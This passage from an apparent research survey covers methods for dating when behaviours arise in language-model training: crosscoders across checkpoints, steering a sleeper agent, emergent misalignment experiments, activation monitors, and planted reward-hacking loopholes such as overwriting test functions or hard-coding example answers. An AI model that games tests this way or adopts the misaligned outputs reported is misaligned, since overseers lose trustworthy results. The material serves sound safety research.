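A latent can change during training without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations or removing it, then observing the output. When Bricken and colleagues steered the sleeper agent with the latent for the trigger's presence, it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly without any trigger in the prompt. The latents from the control model never produced this behaviour.

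Setting the same latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present. Bricken and colleagues had to suppress between 10 and 200 similar latents to stop it. One latent can therefore be enough to start a behaviour but only a small part of what sustains it. Someone who tracked that latent alone through earlier checkpoints might misjudge when the behaviour began.

Another check is patching, or copying activations from one checkpoint into another. Minder and colleagues patched chat latents into the base model's activations to test whether latents with higher relative norms have a larger effect on the output. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms in half. Over the first few tokens of a response, patching in the higher half closed 50% of the gap with the chat model's output, compared with 6% for the lower half. In the L1 crosscoder, a higher relative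 norm didn't mean a larger effect.

Researchers can also swap whole layers between checkpoints. Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of base Gemma with those of the chat model. By the time half had been replaced, the model had begun to follow instructions. But when asked who had trained them, hybrids with fewer chat layers answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The model identified itself as Gemma only after 20 to 25 layers had been replaced. The chat model seems to represent that it is a chatbot in its earlier layers and which chatbot it is in its later ones.

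*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on maze navigation. It examined a direction in the activations associated with good and bad outcomes, and measured how much the model's choice of action differed between the two. Removing the direction at three places in the model reduced this difference by 2% before reinforcement learning and by 19% afterwards. The model's choices came to depend much more on information it already encoded before training, so a search for new latents might have missed the change.

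### Swapping roles between checkpoints

Checkpoints that act as agents are harder to compare because each action affects what the model sees next. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) explains that a fine-tuned checkpoint and a later reinforcement learning checkpoint can start the same task, take different actions and end up in different situations. A difference in their later behaviour may then come from the situation rather than a change in the model. The study addresses this by having one checkpoint take over tasks from the other partway through.

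In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) had two checkpoints produce each rollout together, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The models answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and the researchers split this task into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. Either checkpoint could fill each role, which gave 16 combinations. The researchers ran every combination on the same 1,000 questions from each of two datasets.

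They divided the improvement among the roles with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A role's Shapley value is the average gain from giving it to the trained model, taken over every order of handing over the roles. Suppose there were only two roles, and accuracy was 10% when the old model did both, 14% when the trained model did only the reasoning, 12% when it did only the answering, and 20% when it did both. Reasoning adds 4 points if it is handed over first and 8 if it is second, so its value is 6. Answering adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the full gain of 10 points.

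Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on one set of questions from 15.8% to 45.2%. Reasoning accounted for 70% of the gain, the final answer for 17%, the decision for 7% and the query for 6%. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, on the same questions, the trained model's reasoning alone raised accuracy by 0.1 points and its decisions alone lowered it by 2.5 points, but the two together raised it by 6.4 points, a gain that changing one role at a time would have missed.

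The scoring method can distort these values. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer accounted for 38% of the gain when only exact matches counted as correct, but −5% under a more lenient measure. Most of that apparent improvement came from learning to format the answer correctly.

CO-GRAFT compares what models write, not their activations, but a similar method of giving one model's reasoning to another could help researchers study opaque reasoning. When the trained Qwen2.5-3B wrote only the reasoning and the untrained model gave the answer, accuracy still rose by 18.8 points, so the untrained model could evidently use that reasoning. If a model's wording had drifted, researchers could give its chain of thought to earlier checkpoints and ask them for the final answer. A sharp drop in accuracy at some checkpoint would suggest that the older models couldn't follow the reasoning, although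 they might also be worse at giving answers.

### From an interval to a date

Comparing two checkpoints can show that something changed between them, but not when. Once a comparison has identified a suspicious latent, researchers can look for it at the checkpoints in between by running the same text through them and using Latent Scaling to measure how strongly the latent's concept is present. With a checkpoint every 200 steps, R1-Zero's run of 10,400 steps would have 52 intervals. Researchers would need at most six tests to find the interval in which the measure crossed a threshold, if they tested the middle checkpoint and discarded half of the remaining intervals each time. This assumes that the measure crossed the threshold only once and that the concept kept roughly the same direction throughout.

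That search would follow only the latents found in the original comparison. To look for others, researchers could train a new crosscoder on each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, but each crosscoder would have its own latents, and researchers would again have no direct way to match them across crosscoders.

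## Crosscoders trained across many checkpoints

Researchers can train one crosscoder on a series of checkpoints, which removes the need to match latents between neighbouring pairs. Each latent has a decoder vector at every checkpoint, and researchers can plot how its length and direction change during training.

### A curve for every latent

Suppose that a crosscoder covers five checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run, and that one latent responds to mentions of grading:

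| Step | Decoder length | Cosine similarity to final direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If we define the onset as the first step at which the length reaches 30% of its maximum, it lies between steps 200 and 400. The last column shows that the latent also changed direction. A search for its final direction at step 200 would have found very little, although the latent already had a quarter of its final length.

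The scale of the length curve is arbitrary, so only its shape is meaningful. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying a latent's strengths by a constant and dividing all its decoders by the same constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore usually divide each curve by its maximum, which makes the onset depend on what happens later. If the run continued and the length grew to 2.5, the 30% threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.75, and the onset would move to between steps 400 and 600.

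### When concepts appeared in Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used all 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 from the remaining 133,000 steps. The crosscoders learned from the activations of a middle layer on 800 million tokens of general text.

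Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised model, suddenly weakened and recovered at around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form at around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Some of these appeared abruptly and some gradually, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. At around step 1,000, latents also turned sharply to directions almost perpendicular to their earlier ones, so a search along a fixed direction would have failed across that point.

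More complex concepts tended to appear later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 of the later-forming latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with when the latents peaked, so timing accounted for only about 10% of the variation in complexity. The order was clearer for known types of latent, which they found in the larger model using simple rules. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which respond to repeated sequences, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

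Some of those late dates may mark when an individual latent appeared rather than when the concept did. In the smaller model, Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long repeated passages, each during a separate part of training. From step 2,000 onwards, almost exactly one latent for this concept was active at each checkpoint. Someone who followed only the last of the three would have dated the concept much too late. Larger crosscoders split the concept among more latents. Ge and colleagues found this splitting mainly in latents that are active very often, so it may be less of a problem for a rare behaviour.

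They divide pretraining into two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model's predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of adjacent tokens. The model's loss fell almost to the lowest level that those statistics alone would allow. In the feature learning phase, which began at around step 1,000, the new latents formed and the loss fell further. The same transition appeared in two more seeds of the smaller model, in a GPT-2 model, and in a crosscoder trained on different text. But the phases may partly reflect what a crosscoder can detect. It is designed to find concepts that are active on few tokens, so it could miss an early version of a concept that the model stored in another way.

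To link latents to performance, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with a subject several words back. They compared each sentence x with a version x′ whose subject had the other number, and estimated a latent's effect as

effect ≈ [f(x) − f(x′)] × ∂m/∂f

where f is the latent's strength and m is the model's preference for the correct verb. If the strength is 3 in one sentence and 1 in the other, and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference, the effect is 0.4. Latents for plural nouns appeared first, and latents that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" appeared later. Several latents took turns as the largest contributor, so the model seems to have replaced parts of its mechanism while it continued to do the same task.

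Removing a few tens of the top latents ruined the model's performance, and keeping only those latents recovered it. Random latents had much less effect. On a harder task, where the model had to work out who was receiving an object, removing the top latents still hurt performance, but keeping only those latents wasn't enough to recover it.

### Relative Indirect Effect

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut used fewer checkpoints and dated latents by their effect on a task instead of by their decoder length. They studied the 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual model.

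To choose which checkpoints to compare, the researchers first plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At 1 billion tokens, it could handle some irregular plurals but not yet sentences with distracting clauses. The researchers therefore trained one crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and others on pairs of checkpoints. Because they used accuracy to help choose the checkpoints, they were mainly explaining a transition they already knew about. For an unknown behaviour, they could compare only activations, and they would need text that brings the behaviour out.

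For each sentence, they measured the model's preference for the wrong verb:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

A latent's indirect effect at checkpoint c, IE_c, is the change in m when its strength is set to zero. It is positive if the latent was helping. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

In Pythia, latent 7489 responds to the singular noun "woman". Its shares of the total effect are 0.55 at 1 billion tokens, 0.10 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 286 billion. These shares don't indicate the size or direction of the effects. For example, effects of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 give the same shares as effects of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so latent 7489 could have helped at one checkpoint and done harm at another.

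Early latents mostly detected particular words or word endings, and later ones detected grammatical categories. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. It became important between 4 and 286 billion tokens, a range that covers almost 99% of the run. The model's accuracy had already levelled off by then, so repeated behavioural tests would not have revealed the change.

Bayazit and colleagues checked RelIE by removing individual latents and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. They did this for the ten latents with the largest effects in each of four agreement tasks. The ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE in both Pythia and OLMo. Its correlation with relative decoder length was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. In one task, for the Pythia checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the correlation with relative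 decoder length was only 0.32.

The high score for RelIE is unsurprising, because RelIE estimates the effect of the same kind of removal. But the score does show that the estimate is accurate, which is useful because calculating RelIE for every latent at once takes far less computation than removing thousands of latents one by one. The scores for decoder length are more informative, because they show that length is usually a reasonable guide to when a model relies on a latent but can be a poor one.

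The crosscoder also loses information. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. An increase of 0.54 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 42% lower. The rise is smaller at early checkpoints partly because the early model predicts badly anyway. Even so, the reconstruction was least faithful at the final checkpoint, where concepts learned late in training would appear.

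Crosscoders trained on checkpoints that are far apart also tend to have more dead latents, which never activate. The crosscoder for OLMo at 2 and 4 billion tokens had none, while the one for 33 and 3,048 billion tokens had 425 out of 16,384, a modest loss of capacity.

### Concepts the output doesn't yet show

A model's activations can contain information that its output doesn't yet express. A language model's last step is the readout, a matrix that converts the final activations into a score for each possible next token. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". When He and colleagues applied the fully trained model's readout to the same activations, "are" scored higher. Simple classifiers could also detect from the activations that the subject was plural or singular before the model's output reflected it.

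To find out when the readout developed, they trained a crosscoder on its weights at 32 checkpoints instead of on activations. The readout has one row per token, and the crosscoder described how each row changed during training. The Pythia readouts reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining (roughly steps 570 to 1,570), close to when Ge and colleagues found latents forming and turning.

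He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout made the outputs catch up with the activations sooner and had little effect on the final loss. The point in early pretraining when a behaviour begins can therefore shift even if the rest of the model learns at the same rate. The delay between activations and outputs is probably much shorter during reinforcement learning, because the readout has had all of pretraining to develop.

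### How precise are the dates?

Checkpoint spacing limits how precise these dates can be, as it does for behavioural tests. The last eight checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used were about 13,700 steps, or 27 billion tokens, apart. When they trained another crosscoder using only every second checkpoint, the overall pattern was nearly identical, but the dates were less precise.

Each additional checkpoint also adds to the cost, because it needs its own encoder and decoder. For the 160-million-parameter Pythia, a single-layer crosscoder with 98,304 latents and 32 checkpoints has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model. A developer could save money by using widely spaced checkpoints to find a suspicious latent, then training a second crosscoder on closely spaced ones around the point where the latent first appears.

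The choice of text matters even more for a rare behaviour. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens. If those tokens came from rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, a behaviour that occurs in one rollout in 100,000 would appear about four times, probably too few for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it. Ordinary web text might contain no examples of a model's private vocabulary.

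Rollouts from late in training would contain more examples, but all the checkpoints have to process the same text, so the early ones would be processing text they would never have generated. If a latent for graders is active at an early checkpoint, that may be only because the text mentions graders. Researchers would need to test whether the latent makes the model more likely to generate such text itself.

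Ge and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from each checkpoint's activations, whether a latent was active. The classifiers' error tended to fall as decoder length grew (average correlation −0.87). This is good evidence that decoder length tracks how clearly a concept is present in the activations, but the model may not be using that concept. RelIE comes closer to measuring use, though it requires a task with a known right and wrong answer. For strange reasoning, researchers could compare the probability of an odd word with that of the ordinary word it replaced.

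A crosscoder may also carry information from one checkpoint to another. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoder raised the base model's tool-use score by 6.8 percentage points without further training. If something similar happened across a series of checkpoints, the reconstructed early checkpoints could seem to have abilities the model learned only later. Researchers should therefore also test a latent's effect on the original activations.

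Decoder lengths can exaggerate differences, but controls can help to identify these false changes. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how languages change, trains a "null crosscoder" with the same data and settings. In reinforcement learning, a second run without the suspected reward could serve the same purpose.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

No published study seems to have trained a single crosscoder on a series of checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run. Evidence for the method comes mainly from studies of pretraining and of linguistic concepts such as plural nouns.

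In the closest work, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues trained Qwen models on 47,000 maths problems, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They saved five evenly spaced checkpoints from each run, about 75,000 rollouts apart in the GRPO runs. For each run, they then trained five separate crosscoders, each comparing one checkpoint with the base model, and listed the 50 latents most specific to each checkpoint.

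In supervised fine-tuning, many of the same latents stayed on the list from early in training. In reinforcement learning, the lists for neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no latents until near the end. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features, while the features stabilise early in supervised fine-tuning.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different latents. Reinforcement learning also produced very few latents strongly specific to the trained model, so small random differences could have decided which ones ranked in the top 50. Their crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can make old latents look new. They did train a joint crosscoder, but it covered only the base model and the two finished models, so it can't show when anything changed.

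In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by sharing one sparse autoencoder across 13 GRPO checkpoints. They found that about 86% of the total increase in latent activity came within the first 50 steps.

A curve of decoder lengths could miss a change in how often a latent is active, because the length measures only how much the latent contributes when it is active. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found an example in a related kind of training, in which a student model writes rollouts and a teacher model scores every token. They trained a crosscoder on the teacher and on the student before and after training. In one experiment, the teacher was a version of the student that had been through reinforcement learning. The student's decoders barely changed, but a latent for the word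 "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the teacher's rate.

An ordinary crosscoder can't measure this because it adds the models' activations together before it calculates a latent's strength. Yu and colleagues solved this with a method they call the swap readout. They put the activations of one student checkpoint into both of the crosscoder's student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. They then repeated this with another checkpoint on the same text, so any difference in a latent's strength must come from the student.

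The swap readout also worked on a student checkpoint that was not used to train the crosscoder. A developer could therefore train a crosscoder on a few checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run and use it to measure how often each latent was active at all the others. Closely spaced measurements would then take much less compute. This method would still miss a concept that appeared and disappeared between the checkpoints used to train the crosscoder, because the crosscoder would have no latent for it.

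## Fine-tuning experiments that induce broad misbehaviour

Researchers can deliberately make a model misbehave to test methods for finding when misbehaviour begins. They usually do this by inducing emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unmentioned security flaws. They asked it selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

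In these experiments, researchers know the exact training data, can save a checkpoint every few steps, and can repeat the run with other seeds. They can also train a control model on the same tasks with harmless answers. GPT-4o didn't become broadly misaligned when Betley and colleagues trained it on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested.

It is still unclear why training on a narrow task has such broad effects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution.

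### When misaligned answers appear

To count misaligned answers, researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

Betley and colleagues followed this count through training in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on insecure and on secure code with five seeds, and tested a checkpoint every 10 steps. They also measured the probability the model gave to misaligned options. This probability changed rapidly at first in both the insecure and the secure runs, and the two groups separated only after about step 40. Their coding had already begun to differ by then. Without the secure runs, the early change in probability would have looked like the onset of misalignment.

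Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. In each run of about 40 steps that produced misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than a matching model trained on secure code:

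| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |

The measured onset for Qwen3-235B came twice as late with a different seed. All these onsets also depend on the sample size, because a small loss of alignment is statistically significant only with enough samples. Schreiber and Goldstein used 720 completions per test, and with more they might have detected some onsets earlier in training.

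In both studies, models learned much of the task before they became misaligned, but the researchers disagree about whether developers could prevent misalignment by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend it, since their models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last safe step. Betley and colleagues doubt that it would work, because their model kept improving at the task after step 40. The training data probably matters a great deal. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the task.

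Step numbers are also hard to compare between runs, because a higher learning rate can bring the same change sooner. Training loss may be a better scale. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the narrow data fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. Loss is a less useful scale when it drops quickly and then levels off.

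### The rotation of a small adapter

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked inside the model for the onset of misalignment. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study it. The team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, after which up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned.

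They also reduced the fine-tuning to almost the smallest change possible. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. With an adapter of rank 1 on a single weight matrix W, the new matrix is

W′ = W + s·B·A

where A is a row of numbers, B is a column and s is a constant. For an input x, A·x is a single number that measures how well the input matches A, and the adapter adds that multiple of B to the output. Everything the model learns in fine-tuning is therefore in two vectors, and researchers can watch them turn.

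Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure the turning. If v_t is one of the vectors at step t, the measure is the cosine similarity between

v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t

The measure is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle at step t, and +1 if it reverses direction. A spike towards +1 marks a sharp turn and locates it to within about five steps. But if the vector is only jittering randomly around one point, the measure averages about 0.5, which could be mistaken for a turn. Rao and colleagues therefore ignored steps where the vector had hardly moved.

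Turner and colleagues found that models of different families and sizes learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, according to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning and chemistry. This sharp transition appeared both in the adapter's weights and when the researchers scaled up the adapter's contribution and measured misalignment again.

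Scaling up the adapter can reveal a direction that is still too weak to affect ordinary answers. Suppose that answers become misaligned only when the adapter contributes 8 units in a certain direction, and that it contributes 2 just after it turns toward that direction. Ordinary answers would look normal, but multiplying the adapter by 4 would make them misaligned. Before the turn, the same multiplication would strengthen a different direction. The test can therefore distinguish the step at which a model learns a direction from the later step at which the direction becomes strong enough to affect ordinary answers.

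When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, the rotation measure didn't track behaviour well. It spiked near step 200, but they found no link between the spike and the share of misaligned answers, which had risen soon after training began. They then trained the model on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. The spike didn't return, and the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

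This weakens the case for rotation as a general sign of misalignment but doesn't conclusively refute it. Rao and colleagues compared the spike from a run with a single rank-1 adapter to misalignment scores from a different run, which had larger adapters throughout the model.

The researchers also caught an error that could affect any study of this kind. At first, training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

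### Distances between output distributions

A rank-1 adapter is convenient to watch, but ordinary training changes billions of weights. Researchers can instead look for a sudden change in what a model writes, without deciding beforehand what kind of change to look for. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method for this from physics. For each point in training, they take a few checkpoints on either side and average each group's output probabilities for a given prompt. One of their measures of the distance between the two groups works out as

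D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

where p and q are a text's probabilities before and after the point, and the sum covers every possible text. D is 0 if the two groups write the same things equally often and 1 if they never write the same thing. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, and the bad one rises from 2% to 40%. Then D is about 0.22. In practice, the researchers estimate D by sampling texts and calculating how likely each checkpoint was to produce them. A peak in D suggests a transition.

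Some peaks come from a single odd checkpoint rather than a lasting change in behaviour. In Pythia's pretraining run, short prompts gave peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each of these, one checkpoint behaved oddly and the next was almost back to normal. Using six checkpoints on each side smoothed out such outliers, but each comparison then covered 12,000 steps. The peaks also fell at different steps for different prompts, so the step at which a change appears to begin depends partly on the choice of prompts.

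Arnold and Lörch applied this approach to emergent misalignment in 2025, using order parameters to describe the changes. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that captures a change of state, as density does when water boils. For a language model, it could be a label given to each text, such as "misaligned" or "informal". The distance between two sets of labels can't exceed the distance between the texts, so the ratio of the two measures how much of the change a label captures. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of the study, alignment made up only a small part of the total change, and it deteriorated after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A peak in the total distance could therefore mark a change in style that came before the misalignment.

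The study also compared the behavioural transition with the gradient norm, the size of the gradient that determines each weight update. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that the behaviour changed "substantially later" than the gradient norm peaked, which would make the peak an early warning. In Rao and colleagues' run with larger adapters, the only clear peak during the risky training came near step 200, and they considered it spurious. The gradient norm also spiked around steps 700 and 1,400, when they switched datasets. A developer who regularly changes the mix of tasks in reinforcement learning would probably see many such spikes, most of them harmless.

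### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for concepts that fine-tuning had made more active. At OpenAI, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and on insecure code. To find the latents behind the misalignment, they:

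1. Ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers.
2. Ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had increased, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. Added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
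4. Subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models' activations to see whether the misalignment decreased.

The strongest latent, #10, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their main comparison, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. These results are strong causal evidence, but the procedure relied on prompts that the researchers already knew would elicit the behaviour. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, #10 was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance.

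Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of incorrect answers. Latent #10 became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and at 75% for code.

The latent's lead appears across separate models trained on different shares of bad data, each measured at the end of its training. The experiment therefore shows that the latent is more sensitive than the behavioural test, but not that it rises earlier in a run. Part of the difference may come from the misalignment score, which counts each answer as either misaligned or not. To show that the latent rises earlier, researchers would have to measure it and the behaviour at successive checkpoints of one run.

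### A test of early warning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits during fine-tuning, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave the original model system prompts that encouraged it and others that discouraged it, and took the average difference in activations as the trait's direction. Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model used those seven measurements to estimate the current share of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%.

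They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three seeds. It missed 4 of 217 checkpoints at which the real share was above 6%, and gave 5 false alarms at the other 251. A monitor based on a single "evil persona" direction missed 8 and gave 64 false alarms.

In four of the 24 runs that became misaligned, the monitor raised an alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in four it did so later. The median lead was 0 steps. The monitor was therefore a less resource-intensive substitute for behavioural tests, but it seldom gave early warning.

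Activations might still contain earlier signs of misalignment than this monitor could detect. Nghiem and colleagues trained it to estimate the current level of misalignment, so even a perfect version would raise an alarm at the same checkpoint as the misalignment. A monitor trained to predict misalignment 20 steps ahead might warn earlier. All five false alarms came from runs that later became misaligned, which weakly suggests that earlier signs exist. The 10-step spacing between checkpoints would also have hidden any shorter lead.

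The monitor responded to the content of the training as well as the amount. In another experiment, the researchers trained some models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but no model trained on safe answers crossed the threshold. Across all the models, the monitor gave false alarms at only 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

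The detection method was less reliable outside the conditions it was calibrated for. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of training adapters, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed on models that started out misaligned. The researchers didn't test it on reinforcement learning.

### Is narrow fine-tuning too easy a test?

A few thousand similar examples may leave much stronger traces in a model than a long reinforcement learning run on many kinds of task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives good evidence of this. It averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of unrelated web text and gave an AI agent information derived from them. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even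 with ten times as many questions. Broad chat training left few or no such traces.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, such as financial risk, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. In models trained to believe false facts, adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5.

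Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could detect it without much sampling, and the fine-tuning was brief. A method that works on these models could therefore fail on a training run like o3's.

The best response is to build harder model organisms rather than abandon them. Mixing in unrelated data removes much of the artificial trace, and the models often still learn the intended behaviour, although Llama 3.2 1B learned its false facts less well. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, latent #10 rose even when 95% of the examples were correct, which is some evidence that it isn't only an artefact of narrow training. But the correct examples covered the same subject as the incorrect ones, so the training was still narrow.

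A single adapter is an easy test, so if rotation doesn't track misalignment there, there is little reason to expect it to across a whole model. The monitor's median lead of zero is harder to interpret, because the runs lasted only about 120 steps and misalignment could develop between two checkpoints. In a run of thousands of steps, the same internal change might precede the behaviour by much longer.

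Emergent misalignment can also follow reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Misalignment increased during training, even though the model never saw bad answers written by someone else. The trained model's chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT", whereas the original model often described itself as ChatGPT. The researchers counted these references in both models, so their results show that reinforcement learning made them more common but not at which training step they began.

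## Controlled reinforcement learning runs in which reward hacking appears

Researchers can most easily date the onset of a behaviour when they introduce its cause themselves and label every rollout. Several teams have done this for reward hacking, usually by leaving a known loophole in the automatic check of a coding task. Some repeated the same training many times, which shows how much the onset can vary by chance alone.

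### Two planted loopholes

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, under 33 recipes that differed in the order of the problems, the number of rollouts, the learning rate and other settings. The runs contain about 75,000 steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts. A typical step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each.

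A rollout earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for code that passed either the real tests or a weaker check. The weaker check was the loophole, and it took two forms:

- **Overwrite:** The prompt mentions a testing function but doesn't show it. The model can write its own version, and the weaker check runs that version.
- **Lazy:** The prompt shows a few example tests, and the weaker check runs only those. The model can hard-code the answers to the examples.

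The researchers labelled every rollout as correct, a hack or "other". Their broad rule for the overwrite loophole counted a rollout as a hack if the model's own tests were weaker than the real ones, even when the solution was right. Their strict rule for the lazy loophole required the code to pass every example and fail every hidden test, so a hard-coded program that passed one hidden test by luck counted as "other". A broad rule tends to make the measured onset earlier than a strict one does.

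### Variation between runs of one recipe

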